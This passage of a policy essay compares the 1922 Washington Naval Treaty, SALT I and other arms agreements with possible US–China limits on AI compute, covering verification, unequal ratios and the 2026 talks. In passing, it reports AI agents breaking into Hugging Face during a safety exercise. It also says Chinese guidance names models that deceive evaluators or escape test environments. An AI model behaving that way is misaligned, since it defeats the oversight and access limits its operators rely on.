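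An equal limit on electric power would treat China in much the same way. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty suggests a better arrangement, in which both countries have the same limit in FLOP/s and observers convert power readings differently for each. When the United States corrected for the rock at Semipalatinsk, it made its estimates of Soviet yields more accurate without raising the Soviet limit. Different conversions for American and Chinese data centers would likewise keep the legal limit equal, which would be easier to defend in the United States than extra megawatts for China.

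The errors are also similar in size. The Nevada formula overestimates a 150-kiloton Soviet test by a factor of 3.1. An observer who assumed that a Chinese data center was as efficient as an American one would overestimate its speed by a factor of 2.3 with 2025 machines and 9.4 with 2026 machines.

However, the rock under a test site does not change, so seismologists could keep improving their formula for Semipalatinsk long after the site closed in 1991. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports a new version that closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s. A conversion from megawatts to FLOP/s, by contrast, may be wrong within months. If the owner of a Chinese site replaced its CloudMatrix machines with Nvidia's GB200 racks, the site's speed could more than double with no change in its power use.

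The Soviet Union could have tested in different rock only by moving its tests, which the treaty restricted. Even within one test area, the conversion from seismic magnitude to yield varied. Ringdal (1989) used yields that Soviet scientists had published and found a difference of 0.13 magnitude units between two explosions in different parts of the area, enough to change an estimated yield by about half. A single conversion for all of a country's data centers would be much less reliable, because they may contain several generations of chips from different companies.

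The 1990 protocol is therefore a more useful model for AI than the 1988 experiment, because it provided for measurements at each large test rather than relying on a conversion established once. Data center inspectors would similarly have to measure speed and power again whenever the owner installed new chips. They would also need some assurance that the hardware had stayed the same between visits, because a data center runs continuously, while a nuclear test is a single event that both sides can prepare to measure.

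Such inspections would also reveal more than geological data did. Accurate figures for the efficiency of Huawei's chips in actual use would show American officials how well their export controls were working and where to tighten them, whereas knowing the density of Soviet rock gave the United States no obvious way to weaken the Soviet arsenal. Manufacturers already publish ratings, but not how many chips fail, how well they work together or which ones a military laboratory has. China would want to keep this information from the United States, and American companies would have similar reasons to protect theirs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information.

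Nuclear inspectors faced a milder version of this conflict. The most accurate way to measure a yield is to analyse the explosion's radioactive debris, which gives an error of about 10% but may require information about the bomb's design. CORRTEX was less accurate but could be used without examining the weapon. Inspectors of data centers could make a similar compromise by running an agreed test program and recording only its speed and electricity use, without seeing the owner's models or data. However, the owner would have an incentive to slow the chips down during the test so that inspectors underestimated what the site could do with the same power. To rule this out, inspectors would have to identify the chips, which would reveal some of what the owner wanted to hide.

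## Unequal numbers in the naval treaty of 1922 and SALT I

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same written limit, but two other arms agreements set unequal limits for rivals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Fifty years later, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) left the Soviet Union with 38% more launchers for long-range missiles than the United States. In both cases, the government with the smaller number had good reasons to sign, but opponents at home still attacked the number.

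### Five, five and three

After the First World War, the three largest navies were heading for a shipbuilding race. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, describes American talk of a fleet larger than Britain's and a Japanese plan for eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. The war had left Britain nearly bankrupt. Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) gives a shared wish to save money as a principal reason for the Washington conference. The navy was the largest item in Japan's budget.

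Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing to stop building capital ships, the largest warships of the time, for ten years and to scrap many of those afloat. The table compares his proposal, as Naval Gazing reports it, with the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). All figures are in tons.

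| | Hughes's proposal | Treaty limit for replacement ships | Existing and unfinished ships each could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 525,000 | 525,850 |
| Britain | 600,000 | 525,000 | 558,950 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 | 301,320 |
| Japan as a share of the United States | 60% | 60% | 57% |

The 1922 treaty limited the capital ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, and allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The 5:5:3 ratio also applied to aircraft carriers, with 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan.

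At first, Britain could keep about 33,000 tons more than the United States. Hughes had planned extra tonnage for Britain because it had stopped building earlier and had fewer modern ships. This small allowance of extra quantity to make up for lower quality would have ended once new ships replaced the old ones.

Japan wanted a 10:7 ratio of American to Japanese tonnage. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, explains that Japanese planners expected an attacking fleet to need at least 50% more strength than the defender. If Japan had 70% of American tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, slightly too small to attack with confidence. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as large, enough to attack with confidence.

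American officers had done a similar calculation. Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* says they wanted a navy at least one and two-thirds the size of Japan's, a ratio of 5:3, so that they could fight in the western Pacific. No ratio could satisfy both navies, because each wanted to be confident of winning the same war. But the two governments were arguing over only 52,500 tons, the difference between 70 percent of the American limit (367,500 tons) and what Japan received. That equals one and a half battleships at the treaty's maximum of 35,000 tons each.

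### What Japan received in return

Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted 60% but asked for compensation, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The three powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, or to enlarge existing repair facilities there. For the United States, the ban covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and several other island groups, but not on its main islands.

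The ban made an American attack harder without changing the number of American ships. A fleet that crossed the Pacific would have to fight far from a well-equipped base, and damaged ships would face a long voyage home. If these difficulties kept a tenth of American tonnage out of the battle, the remaining 472,500 tons would be exactly 1.5 times Japan's 315,000, the lowest ratio that Japanese planners thought an attacker needed. If they kept out a seventh, Japan would be as well placed as with a ratio of 10:7. The compensation may have been worth less than this, since the planners' rule presumably allowed for some of these difficulties already, but it was still large enough to matter.

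Japan also kept the *Mutsu*. Hughes's proposal would have left each navy with one battleship of the newest type, and his list of ships to scrap included the *Mutsu*, which had entered service a few weeks earlier. Donations from schoolchildren had helped to pay for it, and the Japanese delegation argued that scrapping it would badly damage public morale. The other delegations agreed to let Japan keep it. In return, the United States completed two more modern battleships, Britain could build two new ones, and all three powers scrapped more of their old ships. The exception for one ship of 33,800 tons therefore raised all three powers' allowances of modern ships but preserved the ratio.

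Japan also had a financial reason to sign. Naval Gazing points out that Japan's economy was only 18% as large as America's, so 60% of America's tonnage was far more than it could have expected from an all-out race. This assumes Congress would have paid for such a race, which is doubtful because military spending was unpopular in the United States. Katō Tomosaburō still took the danger seriously, saying in December 1921 that Japan could not cope with further American expansion and that only the United States could lend it money. Armaments fell from 47.8% of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4% in 1930.

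Oh argues that Japanese leaders also gained status. They wanted other governments to rank Japan with the Western powers, and joining a treaty among the leading navies served that purpose even with a smaller allowance. However, Japan lost its alliance with Britain, which the conference replaced with a looser agreement among four powers.

American negotiators had little reason to offer Japan more than 60%. According to a discussion on Naval Gazing, their codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that Japan would accept that figure to save the treaty.

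### Tons without fuel

A limit in tons needs a rule for weighing ships. The obvious method was to count a fraction of the fuel, water, ammunition and provisions a ship could carry. American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed more fuel than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American ship would have less weight left for guns, armour and engines than an Italian ship of the same official tonnage.

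The delegates therefore invented "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Suppose the limit is 35,000 tons, and one navy needs 6,000 tons of fuel per ship while another needs 2,000.

| How the limit counts weight | Left for the long-range ship | Left for the short-range ship |
|---|---|---|
| With fuel | 29,000 tons | 33,000 tons |
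| Without fuel | 35,000 tons | 35,000 tons |

Leaving fuel out of standard displacement was only a partial correction, because a ship with larger fuel tanks needs a larger hull, and the hull still counted. Naval Gazing concludes that an American ship would still be weaker than an Italian one of equal standard displacement, but by much less than if fuel had counted.

The standard ton, which excluded fuel, was a fairer unit, but it also favored the United States, which had proposed it. Japan planned to fight near home, where its ships would need less fuel, so it would presumably have gained from a rule that counted fuel. The 5:3 ratio therefore favored the United States somewhat more when measured in standard tons than it would have in fully loaded tons.

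The common unit also did not ensure that navies measured their ships the same way. Ships already completed kept the tonnage their own governments had assigned them, so the totals of 1922 mixed several national methods. The definition of tonnage included provisions but did not specify how many days' worth. In 1931 the British government told Parliament that it did not know whether other navies allowed for the same number of days, according to Hansard (1931), the official record of debates. Designers also looked for weight they could leave out. One method was to leave a ship's torpedo protection dry most of the time, although it was meant to hold liquid.

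The treaty had no inspectors. Each government reported a new ship's displacement, length, width and draft (how deep it sat in the water), which gave the others a rough check, since a ship's weight equals that of the water it displaces. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by misreporting the draft, and claims that Japan cheated extensively. The United States also stretched the rules by listing two converted aircraft carriers at the maximum of 33,000 tons although they displaced 36,000. It justified this by claiming an allowance that the treaty gave for protecting existing capital ships.

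A limit in FLOP/s would resemble the naval treaty's standard displacement, which left out fuel. It would leave out electricity and memory bandwidth, which adds to a cluster's usefulness as fuel added to a ship's range. Its fairness would depend on the number format, much as standard displacement depended on how many days of food a navy put aboard.

### From acceptance to withdrawal

Part of the Japanese navy opposed the ratio from the start. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, who became the leading opponent, regarded 70% as the lowest ratio Japan could accept and called the American proposal "outrageous". Katō Tomosaburō agreed with this view on purely naval grounds but overruled it because he thought Japan's security depended more on its finances and its relations with the United States and Britain.

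He died in 1923. According to a review for The Japan Society, the historian Sadao Asada considers him the navy's last effective leader and argues that the refusal of 70% had alienated a large section of naval opinion. After his death, the Naval General Staff, which favoured a bigger fleet, began to fight the Navy Ministry, which wanted to keep to the treaties.

In 1924 the United States banned immigration from Japan. The law caused protests across Japan and changed how the Japanese saw the naval ratio. Ten years later, Japan's ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told an American diplomat that the Japanese saw the law as branding them an inferior race, and saw the same judgement in the ratio. President Roosevelt dismissed this as "a smoke screen".

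The treaty nevertheless kept its supporters for most of the decade. A committee of the Japanese navy reported in 1928 that the system had benefited Japan. At the London Naval Conference of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller warships, Matsudaira himself negotiated a compromise that allowed Japan 69% as much tonnage as the United States in those classes. Crowds in Tokyo cheered the returning delegates.

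Support collapsed in the next two years. The Great Depression discredited the politicians who had defended both balanced budgets and naval limits, and in May 1932 young officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. The navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, then forced out moderate admirals. *Return to great power competition* describes the navy's campaign for public support, which began in mid-1933. In October 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain. Matsudaira rejected even a treaty that set equal maximums but had Japan promise to build less, because the public would see it as the old ratio in disguise.

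Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. The treaty required two years' notice, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### How far the ratio was to blame

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the unequal ratio contributed to this outcome. Oh contrasts his own account with those of Steven Ward and Rohan Mukherjee. Ward argues that Japan turned against the international order because racial discrimination seemed to put equal status permanently out of reach. Mukherjee argues that rising powers cooperate with institutions that are open to them and procedurally fair, and challenge those that are not. In both accounts, an inferior ratio would matter mainly as a sign of exclusion.

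Oh objects that the timing is wrong. The Western powers rejected Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in 1919, and the United States passed its immigration law in 1924, yet Japan remained committed to naval limits until 1930. He argues that leaders could defend the ratio as a condition of great-power status as long as most of the elite agreed, and that the Depression destroyed this consensus.

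This is a good argument against the claim that the ratio was enough by itself to wreck the treaty, but a weaker one against the claim that the ratio made the treaty fragile. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to show strong and growing opposition among officers during the apparently calm 1920s. An economic crisis can bring down a government without leading it to leave a particular treaty. Katō Kanji's followers had spent a decade repeating a grievance that anyone could understand, that Japan's number was three and America's was five.

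The Depression and political violence put Japan's new leaders in a position to attack this treaty and demand parity, and the ratio is probably why they did so. A ratio of 10:7 might have kept more officers loyal to the treaty in 1922, but it would hardly have helped by 1934, because Japan no longer accepted any ratio.

As technology changed, the battleship ratio also became a less and less accurate measure of the balance between the navies, though it kept its symbolic importance. In a foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May cites Hedley Bull's argument that limits on battleships encouraged navies to develop aircraft carriers and submarines. The conference did not limit total cruiser tonnage, and its maximum of 10,000 tons for a single cruiser soon became the usual size. Japan invested in better ships and in classes that the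 treaty did not restrict.

### More launchers for the Soviet Union

In SALT I, the United States accepted the smaller number although it was technologically stronger. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972, together with a treaty limiting missile defences. The agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. A launcher is an underground silo for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a missile tube on a submarine. The table's figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, except the totals, which are calculated from them.

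| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Each country could exceed its starting level of submarine tubes only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The United States, for example, could replace its 54 old Titan missiles with 54 tubes on three new submarines.

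Washington had several reasons to accept these figures. The agreement counted launchers, not warheads, and the United States was ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target. It also left out long-range bombers, in which the United States had the advantage. American aircraft on carriers and at bases near the Soviet Union did not count, and neither did the nuclear forces of Britain and France.

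A simplified calculation shows how much warheads matter. It assumes that all of a country's missiles carry the same number of warheads, which was not true of either country.

| Warheads per missile (US / Soviet) | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| 3 / 1 | 5,130 | 2,358 |
| 3 / 3 | 5,130 | 7,074 |

If each American missile carried three warheads and each Soviet missile carried one, the United States would have more than twice as many warheads despite having fewer launchers. The extra Soviet launchers partly offset an American advantage in quality. But if the Soviet Union caught up in quality, its extra launchers would put it ahead.

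The freeze also constrained the United States little at first. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes*, American briefing notes from May 1972, the country had no active programme for new submarine missiles when the talks began, apart from multiple warheads. Its next submarine could not enter service before 1978 or 1979, after the agreement was due to expire. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 by 1977, compared with the limit of 62. The notes were a case for the agreement, so they may exaggerate what the Soviet Union would have built. They also include the caveat that it might not have intended to exceed its existing number of ICBMs. If the estimates were roughly right, the numerical limits constrained only the Soviet Union, even though its limit was higher.

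### Senator Jackson's objection

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the Soviet Union, rejected the argument that quality made up for quantity. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, explains that Jackson worried more about the potential of Soviet land-based missiles than he valued American bombers and submarines. One measure of that potential is "throw-weight", the load a missile can carry towards its target. Large Soviet missiles had high throw-weight, so each could eventually carry many warheads.

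The Interim Agreement, reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation (2021), addressed part of this danger by prohibiting both countries from turning launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from putting several warheads on the missiles it was allowed to have.

Jackson could not defeat SALT I, which only two senators voted against, so he proposed an amendment to the resolution approving it. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed the amendment 56 to 35 on 11 September 1972, with the Nixon administration's support.

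The amendment did not define equality, and Jackson's description of it changed during the debate. On 3 August he asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers, with throw-weight taken into account. By 7 September he included bombers. These versions could lead to very different treaties. Equal numbers of launchers would remove the Soviet numerical advantage, whereas a correction for throw-weight could require the Soviet Union to have fewer launchers than the United States. Including bombers would help the Soviet Union, since it had fewer of them.

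Krepon thinks the vagueness was deliberate. Hardly any senator could oppose equality, and Jackson could later judge whether a new treaty had achieved it.

### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The two governments made the figures equal partly by changing what they counted. The total now included bombers, which gave the United States credit for a force that SALT I had left out. The second ceiling limited missiles with multiple warheads, which had made the number of launchers a poor measure of strength.

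Soviet negotiators had wanted to include American aircraft based within reach of the Soviet Union, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, but the Vladivostok total left them out. The accord also set no equal limit on throw-weight, and this omission favoured the Soviet Union. Each side therefore kept an advantage that the equal numbers did not cover. The accord did not settle how to treat cruise missiles, the new Soviet Backfire bomber, or mobile ICBMs.

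The SALT II treaty of 1979 put equal ceilings into a full agreement, but Jackson still judged that it fell far short of his standard. A speaker in the television debate *The United States and SALT* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1979) made the same complaint and said the treaty favoured the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* traces the dispute to different views of the overall balance. Supporters thought small differences between parts of the two arsenals did not matter because the arsenals were essentially equal in power, while opponents thought even small differences mattered because the United States was falling behind. Equal ceilings removed the simplest objection to the treaty, but they could not satisfy people who were worried about that decline.

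### A ranking and an offset

The unequal numbers had opposite purposes in the two agreements. In 1922 an American battleship was roughly as good as a Japanese one, so the ratio kept Japan's fleet weaker than those of the United States and Britain. In SALT I the larger Soviet number compensated for technology in which the Soviet Union was behind. A higher chip or power limit for China would likewise compensate for its less efficient chips. A treaty that fixed American computing at eight or nine times China's, the target that Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest for export policy, would instead keep China behind, and by a much wider margin than the 1922 treaty set for Japan. China would have 11% to 13% of American computing, whereas Japan had 60% of American tonnage.

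Japan could accept a lower rank because its government believed the country would still be safe. The ban on Pacific bases protected its home waters, and the treaty stopped an expensive race against a richer rival. A Chinese government would need similar reasons to feel safe, and would have more trouble finding them if it believed that an American lead in AI computing could neutralize its armed forces. China would also gain less status from a treaty than Japan did by joining the leading naval powers, because other governments already treat China as one of the two leading powers in AI.

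An offset avoids the humiliation of a lower rank, but the American government would have to defend a treaty that allowed China more chips, as Nixon had to defend one that allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. The difference would look much larger than in SALT I, which allowed the Soviet Union 1.38 launchers for each American one. Equal speed with the chips of late 2026 would require 17.5 Huawei Ascend 950DTs for each Nvidia Rubin. An American senator could repeat Jackson's demand almost word for word, and the ratio would be easier for the public to understand than the explanation that a Rubin does far more arithmetic.

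Jackson's worry about future quality would also be more urgent for chips. The five-year term of SALT I suited missiles and submarines, which took years to develop and build. A fixed offset for chips could be out of date within months if Huawei kept to its timetable, so it might have to expire after a year or change automatically with each new generation.

The naval treaty's longer term caused a different problem, because Japan had to live with the same battleship ratio for more than a decade while its politics and ambitions changed. The treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and any member could ask for one earlier if its security had changed. Japan could leave the treaty on its own, but any improvement in its ratio required the consent of the other members, including the United States and Britain. SALT I instead expired after five years unless both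 countries agreed on a replacement. The side with the smaller number could therefore expect better terms by a known date, and Jackson could seek changes in the next treaty instead of trying to defeat SALT I.

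## The US–China talks of 2026 and the terms each side might accept

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, two years after a first meeting in Geneva. There is no public sign that they have discussed compute limits, though officials may have done so in private. The public terms cover an exchange of views, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the American side, human control of military decisions. None of these restricts how many chips a country may own or how large a model it may train.

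### What the two governments agreed

The talks grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, announced afterwards that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI and called the countries "two leading AI powers" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Negotiators held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

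Later that month, President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and promised another exchange by November and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, not only the vastly superhuman kind. According to Mint, China's Foreign Ministry announced the same dialogue and channel but kept the term "artificial intelligence", adding that it "respects the US side's wording".

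The governments have not published rules for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computer systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold based on harm avoids the problem of unequal chips, because the harm to a hospital does not depend on which chips the agent ran on.

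In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the next exchange (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

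Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's published remarks were more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

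Bessent's account may be accurate, but without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which operations count as major, or whether an officer who only approves a machine's recommendation counts as involved. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but gave no figures.

### Washington's position

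Bessent treats military safeguards and the AI race as separate subjects. On the race, he told CNBC, "We must stay ahead." On another occasion, he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

These remarks contain two different objections to a compute limit. If Bessent's worry is that China would continue while the United States stopped, reliable inspections could address it. But if the United States must stay ahead even when China complies, it would have to reject any limit that made the two countries equal.

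Trump has been reluctant to slow down but has shown some interest in rules. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. VOA reports that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). After the summit, Trump said he could accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

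The administration also tightened its limits on China during the talks. The new American rule on chips and rented computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China did not mention chip controls in its account of the meeting.

Some members of Congress want much stricter limits than the administration does. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called on Congress in November to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence. She was calling for American legislation, not a particular bargain with China, and the House does not vote on treaties.

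### Beijing's position

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's government claimed that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Guo made a milder version of this claim on 28 September 2026, when he called for a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance with the United Nations at its centre. In the same remarks, which Xinhua published in Japanese as *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he said China was willing to continue its AI dialogue with the United States.

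Both governments say they want a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a phrase Xi repeated in Shenzhen (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). They may mean different things by it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the May summit and found that they already disagreed about the meaning of "strategic stability". Washington promoted a set of deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. A Chinese negotiator could cite "fairness" against a limit that kept China behind, and an American could cite "reciprocity" against one that gave China extra chips.

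China's response to calls for a slowdown was hostile but left room for negotiation. In September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed pacing the development of the most advanced models. He also wanted to block chip sales to China and preserve America's lead. When Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about this, its spokesman said that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

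Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, thinks the spokesman was responding to the framing rather than taking a position on any particular way of slowing down. This reading fits the statement, in which the spokesman criticized the description of China as a threat and did not address whether China would accept a limit. Zhao also notes that Chinese safety guidance now names models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. Beijing therefore has its own safety reasons to consider limits, although this guidance is not binding.

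Chinese scholars, including Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, suspect that the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological lead (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, said more bluntly, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." He added that this was why China was so committed to AI leadership, a goal that goes beyond equality. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

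Beijing may also expect its position to improve with time. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators believed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that further American restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. A government that shared this view would have little reason to accept a limit based on current chip stocks. In a parallel case, the same Global Times article on Trump's visit describes three-way nuclear negotiations as "neither fair nor realistic" because China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

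### Four designs and three standards

Neither government has commented on the four designs in the table, so the reactions here are inferences from their other statements and from past treaties. The calculations use assumed totals of 10 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1 million for China, roughly the ratio that Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated.

| Design | Equal numbers | Equal capability | Equal burden |
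|---|---|---|---|
| One FLOP limit for both | Yes | For each training run, but not in total | No, the United States gives up more if the limit is high |
| Higher Chinese limit on chips or power | No | In computing speed, if the conversion is right | Disputed, since China pays for more hardware and the United States loses its lead |
| Lower Chinese limit | No | No | Only if burden means percentage cuts |
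| Unequal limits that expire or change | Not at first | Depends on the schedule | Depends on the schedule |

### One FLOP limit for both

If both countries limited each training run to 10^26 FLOP, a 90-day run at the limit would take about 32,500 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization. The United States could do about 300 such runs at once and China about 30. China would gain the right to train models as large as America's, while the United States would keep its tenfold advantage in compute for experiments and for serving users. An American president could still claim that the United States was ahead, though not in the size of its largest model.

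Developers would have to disclose how many chips each large run used, for how long and in which number format. Inspectors would also need to check that a declared run was not part of a larger one. This would expose company secrets, but neither government would necessarily have to publish its total stock of chips.

The obvious way to cheat is to divide one project into several. A developer could stop just below the limit, rename the model and continue training it. It could also train specialized models separately and combine them, or copy a foreign model's abilities by training on its answers. The treaty would therefore have to count all the training that contributed to a model, including earlier versions. That total would still exclude the computation the finished model uses to answer questions.

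American senators would probably object that a high limit would at first restrain only their own companies. Beijing would have less reason to object, because the rule fits its claim to equal rights. It might still refuse American inspectors or demand an end to the export controls that make it more expensive for China to reach the same limit.

### A higher Chinese limit on chips or power

Negotiators could instead limit hardware and allow China enough extra chips or megawatts to reach the same computing speed. If the United States could run 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, China would need about 9.4 gigawatts of Huawei's Ascend 950DT cabinets. Huawei can't currently make nearly that many, so China would have a legal right to equal speed but could not yet reach it.

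China would have to disclose which chips each site contained and how much computing they did per watt. Otherwise, it could fill its larger power allowance with Nvidia chips. At the same ratings, 9.4 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips would give it more than nine times America's permitted computing speed. China could also slow its chips down during inspections so that inspectors would grant it too many megawatts.

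One way to prevent the substitution is to attach the allowance to the chip instead of the country. Each megawatt of Ascend 950DTs would count as about 0.11 megawatts of Rubins, wherever the chips were. This is effectively a limit on computing speed, which could be written more simply in FLOP/s. That would have the same effect and keep the unequal figures in a technical annex.

In the Senate, a treaty that gave China nine times as much electrical power would invite the complaint that Senator Jackson made about Soviet launchers, even if both countries could do the same amount of computation. Senators who accepted equal computing in principle could still doubt the conversion from power to computation, which would go out of date as new chips arrived. China's leaders would find the larger figure easier to defend at home, but they might dislike a treaty that rated Huawei's products as inferior.

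### A lower Chinese limit

The third design would set China's total at an eighth of America's, close to the ratio some American analysts suggest for export policy. If the United States froze its stock at 10 million H100-equivalents, China could have 1.25 million. At its estimated 2026 rate of production, Huawei would fill the 250,000 remaining under that limit in less than four months.

The freeze would guarantee the United States a lead, but the country would also forgo 20 million H100-equivalents of growth if its computing would otherwise have tripled in a year. An American negotiator could call this the larger sacrifice. A Chinese negotiator could answer that China was giving up any prospect of catching up, and that no amount of forgone American growth would make up for that.

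The treaty could fix the ratio without capping the American total. If that total reached 30 million, China's limit would rise to 3.75 million. China would accept a lower rank without getting any American restraint in return, and the treaty would hardly slow AI development.

Both countries would have to declare their national stocks of chips, including those rented or owned abroad. China would have an incentive to hide chips so that it could build more. Under a fixed ratio, the United States would also have an incentive to declare too few, because a smaller American total would lower China's limit.

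This design comes closest to Bessent's demand to stay ahead and would probably meet the least resistance in the Senate, though some senators would still oppose any ceiling on American computing. In Beijing, it would confirm Cui's suspicion about American aims and contradict the claim to equal rights. China's leaders might consider it if they feared a dangerous American project more than a permanent disadvantage, or if they received something valuable in return, as Japan did in 1922. The United States has not publicly offered anything comparable.

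### Unequal limits that expire or change

An end date can make unequal duties easier to accept. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, let developing countries delay its controls by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year and stayed below that figure during the delay. After members tightened the treaty, industrial countries had to end nearly all their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of these chemicals, by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

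China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, after members had agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The US Senate had approved the original treaty by 83 votes to 0, even though the treaty gave poorer countries more time to comply.

Nine years later, the Senate objected to a different inequality, this one in a proposed agreement on greenhouse gases. In the Byrd–Hagel resolution of July 1997, which passed 95 to 0, senators opposed any new limits on industrial countries unless developing countries accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. They also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set no emission limits for China, and although the resolution was not binding, President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate.

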